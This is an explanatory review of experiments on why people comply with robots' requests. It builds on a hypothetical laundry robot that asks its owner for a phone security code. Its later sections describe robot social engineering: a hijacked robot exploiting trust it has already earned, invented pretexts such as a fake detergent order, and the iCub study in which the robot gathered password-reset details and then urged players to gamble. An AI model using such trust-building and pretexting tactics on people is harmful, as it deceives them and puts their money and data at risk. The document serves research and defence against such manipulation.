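Some of the Hertfordshire participants mentioned Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which people followed an experimenter's orders to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. Salem and colleagues took this as a hint that those participants saw the robot as some form of authority. The Georgia Tech team suspected that people saw their guide robot the same way. It had its role painted on its side and gave directions when there seemed to be little time to think.

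People can also hand over responsibility to an authority. Ullrich and colleagues suggest this is one reason Robinette's participants obeyed a faulty robot amid real smoke but not in a virtual building. When their own safety seems at stake, people may prefer someone or something else to decide. This explanation fits both results, but the participants did not report such a preference, and real smoke differs from a virtual emergency in many other ways.

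Experiments on whether people comply more with a robot that has authority have had conflicting results. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) describes one earlier study in which people were more likely to comply with a robot that seemed to have more authority than the experimenter, and another in which they complied more with a robot that did not act as an authority. People who had to do a tedious computer task protested more when a robot ran the experiment than when a human did, and they were less likely to accept punishments from a robot.

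People sometimes ignore a robot's orders entirely. In *Too good to be true* (2024), a small humanoid called Nao offered people cookies. Twenty-one people stole cookies from it, and nine touched it uninvited, eight of them pressing its power button repeatedly. Nao told them not to touch it, or not to take a cookie without its permission. Two people walked away quickly, but most of the others were amused and touched it even more, until the experimenters had to step in. Nobody stole from the human who offered cookies in the same study.

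So people do not obey a robot just because it is a robot. The guide at Georgia Tech had a role that people recognised, and Sunflower spoke for an absent host in the host's own house. Nao had no comparable role. A laundry robot is closer to Nao, since its owner normally gives it orders. A care robot that reminds an elderly person to take medication and exercise is different, because its job is to tell that person what to do.

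### Returning a favour

The owner may also comply because the laundry robot has done a lot for her. People generally feel they should return a favour, and experiments suggest they feel this towards machines too. *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?* (Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example by the psychologist B. J. Fogg. His 76 participants worked on a task with one of two computer agents, one more helpful than the other. Afterwards the agent asked for help creating a colour palette, and people who had worked with the more helpful agent were willing to spend more time on it.

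Lee and Liang applied the idea to robots. Their participants played a trivia game with a robot that helped them or failed to help, and the robot then asked them for a favour. Those it had helped were more likely to agree.

That result partly supports the opposing view. A robot has to know the answers to help in a trivia game, so the robot that gained more compliance was also the more competent one, even though the favour was separate from the game. The first view predicts the same pattern for the laundry robot. But participants more likely complied because they felt obliged to return the help than because they believed in the robot's competence. Its skill at trivia gave them little reason to do it a favour, since the favour did not depend on the robot getting anything right.

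If people comply because they believe the robot is competent, that belief can support any number of requests, but if they comply because they feel indebted, the obligation ends once they have repaid it. They also have to see the robot's work as a favour to feel indebted. Participants in the trivia game got help for free, whereas someone who pays $499 a month for a NEO may feel that she owes the robot nothing.

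People seem to become suspicious when a machine is too generous. *Too good to be true* reports that people rejected free gifts from robots because they inferred bad intentions. In another experiment that Büttner and colleagues describe, a robot played rock-paper-scissors with people and asked them for a small favour during the game, offering some of them extra money. When it later asked for help with a second task, the people it had tried to bribe helped less than the others.

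Büttner and colleagues tested the door-in-the-face technique, which relies on the same sense of obligation. Someone makes an extreme request, expecting a refusal, and then asks for something smaller. The smaller request looks like a concession, and people tend to return it by agreeing. In a pedestrian zone in the German town of Goslar, a humanoid robot asked 53 passers-by to help international students for two hours a week over the next two years. If they declined, it asked them to help once, for about two hours. It made only the smaller request to another 49 people.

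| | Asked for two years first (53 people) | Asked only for two hours (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to two years | 13 (25%) | – |
| Agreed to two hours | 9 (17%) | 25 (51%) |
| Declined everything | 31 (58%) | 24 (49%) |

The trick did not work. Of those who heard the extreme request first, 42% agreed to something, compared with 51% of the others, and the difference was not significant. Surprisingly, a quarter of the people in Goslar accepted the extreme request, compared with at most 8% in the comparable studies with human requesters that Büttner and colleagues cite. They had met the robot a minute earlier and it had done nothing for them, so its record wasn't what persuaded them. But they only had to say that they could imagine it in principle, and none of them had yet given up an evening, so this is weak evidence of what they would really do.

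### After a first small yes

The foot-in-the-door technique works in the opposite order, with a small request first and a larger one later. The usual explanation is that people who agree to the small request come to see themselves as helpful, then agree to the larger one to stay consistent with that self-image. Lee and Liang also tried this technique with a robot. According to Büttner and colleagues, it had a strong effect, and neither the robot's performance nor its credibility influenced that effect.

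That makes sense if the explanation is right, because the technique changes what people think of themselves, not of the robot. It is also the clearest contrast with the trivia game, because a robot must be useful before anyone owes it a favour, but it can get people to agree to small requests without being good at anything.

The Hertfordshire experiment may contain an accidental example. Sunflower always asked about the letters first, so everyone who threw them away had done one odd thing at its request before it mentioned the juice, the laptop or the password. Consistency might have contributed to the near-unanimous compliance with the last two requests, but it cannot have been decisive, since 13 people still refused the second.

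In *The persuasive power of robot touch*, a robot asked people whether they were interested in a course, and those whose hands it briefly touched while asking showed more interest. But when Pepper talked nonsense in the Drexel experiment, its influence over the men's decisions fell, so people do not always comply with a robot that has made mistakes.

A home robot has many reasons to ask its owner for small favors, such as lifting a chair, holding a door or telling it whether a shirt is clean, and she will probably agree each time without much thought. A robot that keeps getting stuck has more reasons to ask than one that works smoothly. If agreeing to small requests makes people more likely to agree to larger ones, the clumsy robot could gain as much influence over its owner as the flawless one, or more.

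## The view that the request matters more than the record

A third view holds that people judge each request by whether it makes sense and what they could lose by agreeing, and that trust a robot has earned in one kind of task does not automatically carry over to another. It starts from refusals like those at Hertfordshire, where almost everyone threw away the letters when the robot asked, but one in three then refused to pour orange juice into the plant.

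A simple rule shows where the robot's record could come in. A person should agree to a request if

B > p × C

where B is the benefit she expects from agreeing, p is the chance that the request is mistaken or dishonest, and C is what she would then lose. Nobody does this sum when a robot speaks to them, but the view implies that their decisions roughly follow it. The record can only affect p, and only if good work is evidence about the request in question. When a robot asks its owner to move a chair, C is so small that p hardly matters, and a clumsy robot will get its way as easily as a flawless one. With the phone code, C may be the contents of a bank account. If the account holds $5,000 and helping the robot is worth $1 to her, she should refuse unless p is below one in 5,000. Her 42 evenings of good laundry cannot rule out a failure rate of 7% even at laundry.

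### A robot at the dormitory door

*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known experiment in which people had no record of the robot's performance to go on. A small wheeled robot with a camera, controlled by a hidden operator, was stationed outside two Harvard dormitories whose doors open only with a card. As people approached, it said, "Hello! Would you let me in?" Signs at the entrances told residents not to let others follow them in, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves who got in that way.

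In some trials the robot stood inside and asked to leave. In others it carried a box of cookies on top, posed as a courier for Robot Grub, a company the researchers had invented, and added that it was making a delivery.

| The robot's request | People on their own who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| To enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| To enter with a delivery | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

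The delivery quadrupled the share of lone people who opened the door, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Many who met the plain robot said they couldn't tell what it was for, a reason nobody gave in the cookie trials. But the disguise added a spoken reason, a company name and cookies all at once. *In automaton we trust*, an article from Harvard's engineering school, quotes Booth as saying that "everyone loved the robot when it was delivering cookies".

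The experiment gives less support to the idea that people weigh the risk of complying. A robot leaving a building is no threat to the people inside, so they should have been much more willing to help it leave than enter. A higher percentage did help it leave, but the difference was not statistically significant. Booth and colleagues suggest that people ignored the robot, even when it posed no security risk, because they saw no purpose in its request.

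The fear of bombs is harder to reconcile with this view. In 15 trials somebody said, either to the robot or in the interview afterwards, that it might be a bomb, and in 13 of those trials they had helped it. They may have assumed that someone else would deal with the danger. The true proportion is uncertain because participants in 18 trials declined the interview, and people who had hurried away from a suspected bomb were perhaps especially likely to decline. Even so, 13 is a surprisingly high number if the risk of helping governed these decisions.

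The groups are a problem too, since they heard the same unexplained request as the lone students. Most groups were pairs. If each member had decided independently, with a 19% chance of helping, a pair would have included someone willing only about a third of the time. Being in a group therefore seems to have made people more willing to help, perhaps because the presence of others reassured them. One group member asked the robot whether it had a card, the only one of the 108 participants to do so, according to Harvard SEAS. The robot merely repeated its request, and the group let it in.

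Research on urban robots that ask bystanders for help gives a better idea of what puts people off helping. In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024), participants refused very few of 216 requests, and when they did, it was because pushing the robot took too much effort or because they had not understood what it wanted. In *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (2024), one participant did not want to be "free labour" for a company but might have helped a non-profit robot, and another was afraid of breaking the machine. A third said that a working robot that needed help seemed untrustworthy, which counts against the idea that a clumsy robot gains influence by asking for more favours.

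### Three packages in a library

Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, kept the robot the same and made its errands increasingly questionable. Students in a university library in Nevada followed a remotely controlled robot carrying three packages and delivered one at each stop. The first stop was a public help desk. The second was outside a common room that looked private and was next to someone's office. The third was an emergency exit with a sign warning that an alarm would sound.

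Nobody opened the emergency exit, even when a robot waited there for a full minute. One student reasoned that "an Amazon delivery driver wouldn't open someone's door". All three students who saw the robot nudge the door thought the robot was malfunctioning, and one ran back to the start to report it.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the robot only beeped and never asked anyone to open the door. Some students were unsure what the beeping meant, and in a separate test at another door, people understood only when the robot said "please open the door for me". People who left the door shut may therefore not have been refusing.

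The common room experiment is more informative. When the packages had no labels, only 2 of 11 lone students took theirs inside. The rest left it on the corridor floor, and one explained that the room might have been off limits. When the label named the person in the office, 5 of 7 went in. The robot also gave three of those seven spoken directions. The label explained the errand without making the robot any more competent. But Washburn and colleagues ran the two versions in different weeks, and if two students had chosen differently, there would be little difference to explain. All seven pairs of friends went in, with or without a label, so company mattered here as it had at Harvard.

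The library experiment also showed that people may overlook a risk they would otherwise have weighed. On a second route, the robot stopped beside another emergency exit, and the researchers later asked participants whether they had noticed it. Of the 14 individuals and pairs whose robot only made sounds, six had noticed the exit, but none of the six whose robot spoke had. The speaking robot said little beyond where to put the packages, yet those who heard it agreed more strongly that it wanted what was best for them, with an average of 4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.41 for the others.

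### How far trust carries

A robot's success at one task changes how much people trust it with another, though the effect shrinks as the tasks become less alike. People therefore do not judge every request entirely afresh. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) had 32 people watch a robot in a laboratory that resembled a studio flat. Each participant saw it succeed or fail at two similar tasks, such as picking up a bottle and a can. Before and after, they rated how much they trusted it to do three other tasks, on a scale from 1 to 7.

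Afterwards, people's trust in the robot to do another task of the same kind differed by only 0.28 points on average from their trust in it to do the task they had watched. The gap was 1.78 points for a different kind of task, such as finding its way round the room instead of picking things up. Trust in the robot to do that task had still shifted, by a smaller but statistically reliable amount. The same people also watched a simulated self-driving car, with similar results. After they saw it succeed, their trust carried over more to easier manoeuvres (a gap of 1.25 points) than to harder ones (2.43).

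Soh and colleagues describe this mathematically by placing tasks in an imaginary space where similar ones lie close together. In one of their models, the similarity of two tasks x and x′ is

k(x, x′) = exp(−d²)

where d is the distance between them. After a first demonstration of x, the underlying score for x′ moves k times as far as the score for x. At a distance of 0.5, the second task gets 78% of the credit, at a distance of 1 it gets 37%, and at a distance of 2 it gets 2%. Making beds is presumably close to folding laundry, and dealing with security codes a long way off. But the distance depends on what else the robot does. If it already reads its owner's messages aloud, a request for the code is much closer to its normal work.

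This is the best evidence for trust transfer, but it concerns only what people think a robot can do. Soh and colleagues assumed that the robots were not deceptive, and participants rated their trust without risking anything. Sharing the phone code requires trust in the robot's intent as well as its ability.

*Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) describes an online experiment with 400 people on beliefs about a robot's aims as well as its abilities. Participants could let a simulated drone choose where to search for targets, or give up points to choose for it. The drones differed in skill and in how much risk they took. Participants then made decisions about two new tasks: mapping, which needed the same skill, and fire-fighting, which involved a similar choice about risk.

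Among the 200 people who knew they were dealing with a robot, beliefs about skill carried over slightly better to mapping, and beliefs about risk-taking carried over slightly better to fire-fighting. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings of skill changed by 0.14 for mapping and 0.17 for fire-fighting, while ratings of risk-taking changed by 0.22 for mapping and 0.16 for fire-fighting. Both beliefs influenced whether people left the drone in control, and overall trust alone predicted their choices less well. People apparently judged what the drone could do separately from what it was trying to do. However, "intention" here meant only the drone's willingness to take risks, and nobody had to consider whether the drone was lying.

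Manor, Parush and Erel, in *Trust Interplay* (2025), tested whether competence can also raise affective trust, the feeling that a robot is caring. Thirty students solved visual puzzles next to a robot that looked like a desk lamp and gave its own answers by pressing buttons. It was always right for ten students, mostly wrong for another ten, and gave the rest no answers. Unlike in the robot dog experiment, a screen showed the students whether each answer was correct.

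Seven of the ten students who had worked with the competent robot said they would trust its solution to a difficult task, compared with one of the ten who had worked with the incompetent one. But only one student in the whole experiment said they would trust the robot to support them when needed. The questionnaire results were similar, so competence did not transfer to affective trust. A study this small could only have detected a large effect, and the robot was a desk lamp, from which few people would expect support. However, the researchers note that attentive gestures from the same robot had raised affective trust in earlier work. The larger robot dog experiment also found no significant effect of competence.

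People also defer to a robot more on some subjects than on others. Gaudiello, Zibetti and colleagues (2015), in *Trust as indicator of robot functional and social acceptance*, asked 56 adults questions with a measurable answer, such as which of two bottles was heavier, and social questions, such as whether a cap or flip-flops mattered more at a swimming pool. iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, then contradicted them on all but the obvious questions, and they could change their answers. On average, they switched to iCub's answer 32% of the time on the measurable questions and 20% of the time on the social ones. One participant said the robot had never been to a swimming pool. Another, a musician, trusted her own ear over the robot's.

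Gaudiello and colleagues also concluded that people do not need to trust a robot's measurements before they trust its social judgement. Only three participants followed iCub on at least half of the social questions, and all three followed it less often on the measurable ones. Three people answering three social questions each is too little evidence to settle the matter. Nobody found out how accurate iCub was, so the experiment shows which questions people think suit a robot, but not whether a good record in one area makes people more likely to follow it in the other.

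### Invented reasons

If people judge a request by whether it makes sense, anyone who controls what the robot says can supply a reason. Suppose the laundry robot asks for the phone code, saying it has ordered more detergent and the shop has sent the code to confirm the payment. The request now sounds like part of doing the laundry. The Harvard experiment shows that this can work, since 16 of 21 people opened a locked door for a robot from Robot Grub, a company that did not exist.

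A much-cited experiment suggests that giving a reason for a small request can increase compliance even when the reason is empty. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), experimenters asked 120 people at a university photocopier to let them go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed without being given a reason, 93% agreed when the reason was empty ("because I have to make copies"), and 94% agreed when the experimenter claimed to be in a rush. When the favour was large, the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%, so the empty reason no longer helped.

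In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman objects that the groups, some with only 15 people, were too small to support such conclusions. A partial replication, Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), failed to reproduce the result. Fewer people gave way to someone who did not want to wait than to someone who felt sick, which suggests they were listening to the reason.

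Nayyar and colleagues borrowed the photocopier wording for a simulated evacuation. Their robot first led each participant in a figure of eight on the way to a meeting room. When the emergency began, it pointed away from the exit that the crowd was running towards. In an earlier experiment with the same set-up, 12% of people followed the robot when it gave no message. In this one, 25% followed when it asked them to do so "because I am a robot", and 44% when it said that it knew the closest exit. The increase to 25% was not significant, so the empty reason may have had no effect, but the good reason clearly worked. The robot's exit was actually no closer than the crowd's, but participants could not check this, and nearly half followed the robot even though it had just navigated badly.

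An invented reason has to suit the robot. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) showed 292 Americans a picture of either a person or a small robot offering a cookie, in some cases with $2 for eating it. Both said they had cookies left over from a meal with friends. Participants rated this story 5.5 out of 7 for plausibility when it came from the person and 2.7 from the robot. Those who found it less plausible suspected worse intentions and were less likely to accept. The researchers did not vary the story, so people who were already suspicious of the robot may have judged its explanation more harshly.

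A laundry robot's story is more plausible if it is about laundry, so the robot's record could help a dishonest request succeed even if no trust transfers from one task to another. If the robot has run out of detergent twice in six weeks, for example, a message about a detergent order sounds routine. None of these experiments tested whether past work makes an excuse more convincing in this way.

Weighing the consequences of a request gives the owner some protection. A good reason persuaded fewer than half of the people at the photocopier when the favour was large, and the participants at Hertfordshire hesitated most over what they could not undo. But the size of those favours was easy to see. Reading out a six-digit code takes a few seconds and is one of the smallest favours a robot could ask for, yet the loss appears only later on a bank statement. Someone who wants the code can lower the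 owner's estimate of p with a good excuse, while her estimate of C stays low because the request looks so small. A stated purpose protects her only if she can check it without relying on the robot.

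## Why the experiments disagree

The sharpest disagreement is between results from the same team, Robinette and colleagues. In their virtual emergency, about half of the people whose robot had guided them badly refused to use it again, but in their smoke-filled corridor, all 13 followed it. The robot's job and mistakes were much the same in both settings, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps what participants thought was happening.

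### Trusting the robot or the experiment

Demand effects may be part of the explanation. At the Hertfordshire Robot House, eight of the 40 participants mentioned the experiment when explaining why they had obeyed. One found the request unusual but "thought it best to do as I was told". Salem and colleagues suspect that the true number was higher, because they never asked about this directly. Some participants admitted in interviews that they were so absorbed by the novelty of the experience that they would have done anything the robot asked.

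Such people raise compliance overall, and they also hide any effect of the robot's record. Suppose that a share d of participants would obey either robot because they are in an experiment. The record can then affect only the others, so

observed difference = (1 − d) × difference among the others

If a good record raised compliance by 30 percentage points among people who decided for themselves but had no effect on the 20% who mentioned the experiment, researchers would see an overall difference of 24 points. If it instead had no effect on the 65% who were on "autopilot", they would see a difference of only about 10 points. The second figure is probably too low, because some of the people who simply followed instructions may have done so because the robot seemed reliable.

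How researchers ask about motives also affects what they find. After the fire alarm, Robinette's team asked participants whether their decision to follow the robot meant that they trusted it. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) object that this question may have nudged people towards saying yes and hidden their other reasons. They asked people why they would comply, without mentioning trust, in three situations involving a robot the person had never met. The robot asks the person to follow it during a fire alarm, to place a driving licence or other ID on its back, or to unplug the internet cable of a nearby cleaning robot that it says has malfunctioned.

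| Request | Would comply | Would comply if a specialist had deployed the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Follow it during a fire alarm | 94% | 96% |
| Hand over ID | 26% | 38% |
| Unplug the cable | 32% | 44% |

These answers come from 50 people who imagined the situations online. In a separate pilot study, 46 people watched videos of two robots making the same requests. Far more of them agreed to unplug the cable, 66% for one robot and 88% for the other. How researchers present a request can evidently change the answer a great deal.

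Many of the reasons people gave had little to do with trust in the robot. One person in the imagined fire wrote that "my only option is to follow". Others made up a role for the robot, such as checking that visitors were supposed to be in the office, or compared it with robots from *Star Wars*. Weerawardhana and colleagues argue that compliance is a sign of trust only when people feel both that they are taking a risk and that they have a choice. People in a fire may feel they have no choice, and people asked to unplug a cable may see little risk. The ID request involves both risk and choice, so it is the best of the three tests of trust. It is also the most like the request for the phone code, and most people refused to show their ID.

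A lack of choice might explain why everyone followed the robot that guided badly through the smoke, but only in part, because they could have left through the door they came in by. People in the pilot studies were also only predicting what they would do, and the robot had no past performance to influence them.

Participants may have obeyed because they felt safe in an experiment, but their behaviour is still relevant to real life. Victims of social engineering also act in settings they assume are safe, and attackers try to make their requests look routine. Salem and colleagues compare their participants to drivers who follow a satellite navigation device into danger with no researcher present. They cite a newspaper claim that such devices are linked to 300,000 car accidents in Britain, though that figure may not be reliable. The Harvard students had not volunteered for an experiment when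 they met the robot at their door, but most of them still let it in when it was carrying cookies.

This reply is convincing about the danger, because people may well do at home what they do in a laboratory. But it doesn't show that the robot earned participants' trust, since they assumed the setting was safe before the robot had done anything. They were also right to think the university would not let them come to serious harm, whereas an owner who assumes the same of a manufacturer could lose her savings.

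### What 40 or 13 people can show

Small samples make it easy to mistake a missing result for a missing effect. At Hertfordshire, the orange juice is the only request that enough people refused to make a comparison informative. Suppose that 20 people met each robot and that both groups complied at the overall rate of 67.5%. The standard error of the difference between the groups, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

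√(2 × 0.675 × 0.325 / 20) ≈ 0.148

The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, or about 29 percentage points in either direction. Even if both groups complied at the same rate in the experiment, the result would be compatible with true compliance rates of 82% for the reliable robot and 53% for the faulty one, a difference most people would call large. An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 40 points or more.

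A similar calculation applies to the smoke experiment. If each person with a bad guide had probability r of refusing to follow it, the chance of all 13 following would be (1 − r)¹³. This falls to 5% when r is about 0.21, so the result is consistent with a refusal rate of up to about 21%, which would matter to anyone designing an evacuation robot.

But chance cannot explain the whole disagreement. In the virtual emergency, people with a good guide and people with a bad one differed by almost 50 points. A gap that large would probably have shown up at Hertfordshire too, and a refusal rate of one half is far above 21%. The robot's record probably mattered less in those two experiments than in the virtual building, even if it mattered somewhat.

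Participants may also misjudge how well a robot has performed. In *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker*, people built a toy racing car with Baxter, an industrial robot that either worked correctly or made mistakes, such as failing to pick up a part. The mistakes had no significant effect on how trustworthy or competent people found it. But the analysis covered only 18 people, and six of them misjudged whether their robot was faulty. Five thought that a faultless Baxter had made a mistake, and one noticed nothing wrong with a faulty one. Half of the participants needed help building the car, so some may have blamed the robot for their own difficulties. When a third of the participants misjudge the robot's performance, comparing the two groups will underestimate the effect of that performance.

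### Which mistakes count

The faulty robots in these experiments made very different mistakes. Rossi (2020), in *Investigating human perceptions of trust and social cues in robots*, asked 50 people to rate 20 possible errors by a home robot from 1 (small) to 7 (big). Putting a phone in the toaster instead of charging it scored highest, at 6.2, followed by revealing the owner's private information to a visitor, at 6.1. Leaving a pet hamster outside in very cold weather scored 5.6. Picking the wrong puzzle piece and putting a drink on the wrong side of the table each scored 2.6. Sunflower's occasional wrong turns at the Robot House would presumably have scored near the bottom too.

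Rossi's team then used these errors in the online storyboard described in *The impact of peoples personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*. A fictional robot called Jace did ten household tasks. For one group, it did all ten correctly. For the other four, it got the first three and the last three wrong, with the errors at each end either all trivial or all severe. A fire then broke out in the kitchen, and participants chose whether to leave it to Jace, deal with it together, deal with it alone, or get out and call the fire brigade.

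Among the 154 people analysed, these choices depended on the errors they had seen (p = 0.001). People who had seen severe errors at both the start and the end were especially likely to reject Jace's help and fight the fire themselves. More people left the fire to Jace when the trivial errors came first and the severe ones last than when the order was reversed, but the difference was not significant.

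Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, in *Evaluating people's perceptions of trust in a robot*, tested the timing of errors with a real robot over a longer period. Six participants came to the Robot House twice a week for three weeks, where a robot called Care-O-bot 4 served them drinks, played games with them and booked restaurants for them. On either the first or the last day, it made two severe errors: it told a visitor something private about the participant and appeared to have left the gas on. At the end, the robot announced a fire in the garage. Of the three participants who had just seen the errors, two left the fire to the robot and one wanted to tackle it with the robot. None of the three who had seen the errors on the first day trusted the robot to deal with the fire.

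This result is the opposite of what we would expect if recent mistakes did the most damage, and Rossi and colleagues conclude that first impressions matter most. But if two of the six people were always going to leave the fire to the robot, there was a one in five chance that both would land in the late-error group. *A matter of consequences* (2024), a later article on robot errors, concludes that errors reduce trust most when they are both early and severe. The evidence that severity matters is much stronger than the evidence that timing does.

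If early errors do turn out to reduce trust more than later ones, Guo and Yang's model of trust as a running estimate will need changing. It adds up successes and failures, so their order doesn't affect the final level of trust.

Whether a robot is clumsy or makes bad decisions seems to matter less, at least when the consequences are mild. In the first of two studies in *On the Impact of Different Types of Errors on Trust*, by Flook, Shrinah and colleagues, 100 people assembled a toy with a robot's guidance. The robot worked correctly, knocked parts off the table, or gave a wrong instruction that later prevented them from finishing. People trusted the faulty robots somewhat less but were about as willing to work with them again, and the effects of the two kinds of error did not detectably differ. Whether the robot acknowledged its mistake also made no significant difference.

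In Flook and colleagues' second study, 60 people each watched Pepper knock over a pile of objects, mistake the experimenter's gender, or make no error. The researchers measured trust by how close people were willing to get to the robot, and again found no difference between the two kinds of error. People who had seen an error walked closer to the robot than those who had seen none, but they also told it to stop sooner when it drove towards them, so it is doubtful whether distance measured trust at all. The researchers suggest that the errors were too harmless to have much effect, or that the laboratory was too artificial to reveal one.

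Neither of those studies included a mistake that cast doubt on the robot's honesty or discretion. That kind of mistake may matter most for the phone code. In Rossi's experiments, the robot told a visitor something private, but this mistake was always combined with other severe ones, so its separate effect is unknown.

### Checking, advice and odd requests

The experiments also measured different kinds of behaviour, and this probably explains more of the disagreement than the type of mistake does.

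| Experiment | What researchers measured | Same job as before? | Did a bad record reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-feeding robot | How rarely people checked on it | Yes | No group had a bad record from the start |
| Virtual emergency | Choosing the same guide again | Yes | Yes |
| Pepper in conversation | Changing decisions on its advice | Yes | Yes, though the faulty session came last |
| Smoke in the corridor | Following the guide | Yes | Not detectably |
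| Robot dog | Following wrong advice on puzzles | No | Not significantly on average |
| Robot House | Carrying out odd requests | No | Not detectably |

In both experiments where a bad record clearly reduced compliance, the robot had earned that record doing the same job. This makes sense because different behaviours depend on different beliefs. People need to believe that a feeding robot can feed a cat before they stop checking it, and that it is probably right before they take its advice, but they can pour orange juice into a plant at a robot's request without believing either.

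The pattern fits the view that people judge each request separately, but there are only six experiments, and they differed in the robots they used and in what people had to lose. The smoke experiment is an exception to the pattern. Rossi reports a further experiment in which people almost blindly trusted a robot's suggestions when a mistake would not have been serious. When the risk was higher, people who had met a version of the robot that followed human social conventions did not trust its suggestions. The stakes may therefore matter as well as the kind of request.

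Comparison is harder still because studies measure trust differently, and the choice of measure can change the conclusion. Flook and colleagues listed the measures used in 11 earlier studies: seven used questionnaires after the event, and only three looked at compliance. At Hertfordshire, the robot's record appeared to affect people's questionnaire answers but not their compliance.

### An experiment that could settle it

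A decisive experiment would put robots in people's homes for several weeks. Researchers would randomly give each household either a reliable robot or one that regularly made mistakes in its chores. Near the end, the robot would make either a request related to its job, such as to run an expensive wash without a check of the settings, or an odd one, such as for a code. Both robots would use the same words and would have asked for the same number of small favours beforehand, because agreeing to small requests may itself make people more compliant.

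Participants would need something real to lose. Salem and Dautenhahn report a reviewer's objection that trust requires a stake, and add that an ethics board is very unlikely to approve a truly risky experiment. A small, fixed loss could satisfy both the reviewer and the board. Each household might receive a payment card with $50 on it, to keep at the end, and the robot would ask for the card's code. Anyone who read out the code would believe the $50 was at risk, but the researchers would pay it in full afterwards. They would also record hesitation and attempts to check with someone else. Before mentioning trust, they would ask people why they had complied.

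The number of households depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that 60% of people comply with the reliable robot and 40% with the faulty one. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.2² ≈ 94

or about 95 people after rounding up. If the true rates were 60% and 50%, each group would need about 385.

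Those figures cover one kind of request. Testing both ordinary and odd requests would take four groups of 95, or 380 households, if each household received only one kind so that one couldn't influence the other. Showing that the robot's record mattered 20 points more for ordinary requests than for odd ones would take about 190 households per group, or 760 in all. At the $499 a month that 1X charges for NEO, the robots alone would cost about $380,000 for 380 households over two months.

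The three-week study by Rossi and colleagues used part of this design: repeated visits, a real robot and severe errors. But it had only six participants and no group with a faultless robot, and it took place in a house owned by the university. *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026) explains why larger studies outside the laboratory are difficult. The robots have to work with little supervision in homes with different layouts and networks, recover from their own failures, and remain useful as their novelty wears off. Some of the robots meant to be reliable would inevitably break down. People with unreliable robots might also give up on them, leaving only the most forgiving households in that group. The researchers would therefore have to follow up everyone who had received a robot.

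The three views predict different results. If trust in a robot is a single attitude that good work strengthens, people with a reliable robot should comply more than people with an unreliable one, both with the ordinary request about the laundry and with the odd request for the code. If people comply regardless of the robot's record, the two groups should differ little on either request. If people judge each request separately, the group with the reliable robot should comply more with the laundry request but little or no more with the request for the code.

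## Experiments in which trust is built and then used

The experiments described so far compared a robot's good record with a bad one. A thief could use a robot to earn someone's trust and then exploit that trust to get something. Researchers in Italy tested this approach with a humanoid robot and a game. A later team tested it over a week of text messages, using an AI that posed as a person.

Using a robot to do this is called robot social engineering. Postnikoff and Goldberg (2018), in *Robot Social Engineering*, argued that such attacks were already possible because robots can persuade, command and lie, as human con artists do. Postnikoff (2020), in a thesis also called *Robot Social Engineering*, reinterprets earlier experiments as attacks, including the cookie delivery at Harvard and the odd requests at Hertfordshire. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on the ethics of social robots,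 argues that a robot might do better than an ordinary computer because people can ignore a computer's suggestion without social awkwardness, whereas a social robot combines their readiness to defer to machines with the obligations they feel towards a companion.

Postnikoff points out that whoever takes control of a robot also takes over its relationships with people. A human con artist has to earn trust, but an intruder who gained control of the laundry robot after six weeks would start with the trust it had already earned from its owner, provided the robot went on behaving normally.

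### A treasure hunt with iCub

Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018), in *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, based their experiment on a four-step sequence described by Kevin Mitnick, a hacker who became a security consultant. The attacker gathers information about the target, builds trust and rapport, exploits that trust to make the target do something, and uses the result to reach a further goal. Alexander Aroyo's doctoral thesis, *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, gives the fullest account of the experiment. It illustrates the sequence with a salesman who sees a woman barbecuing, chats respectfully with her about cooking, and then sells her some meat. The sale is his goal, so he doesn't need the fourth step.

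The 61 participants were Italian adults with an average age of 31. Each went alone into a room that was furnished like a playroom and contained the robot iCub. Nobody told them what the robot was for. They would win €7.50 if they found five hidden eggs within 20 minutes.

iCub first chatted with each participant for three to five minutes, following a script while an experimenter controlled the timing. Between jokes, it asked for the participant's full name, date and place of birth, job and Facebook username, and for the names of their boss, partner, siblings and pets. Most of the questions resembled those that banks and websites ask before letting someone reset a password.

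Then the game began, and iCub ran autonomously. It offered a hint to anyone who touched its chest, and every hint was correct. For each egg, it first pointed to the place, then gave up to three increasingly obvious clues. For an egg under a green chair, the clues were "green with green", "you use it when you are tired" and "under the chair".

When a player had found all five eggs, iCub revealed that there was a sixth. The player could keep the €7.50 or stake it for three extra minutes of searching. A player who staked it would either double the money or lose it all. The robot ended its offer with "I think you should give it a try!"

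In the first stage, 92% of participants answered every personal question. In the last stage, all 37 who had found the five eggs staked their winnings. Asked later whether iCub had influenced this decision, 23 (62%) said yes, three said "in some way", nine said no and two didn't know. Sixteen found the sixth egg and 21 lost, but the researchers paid everyone €15 regardless.

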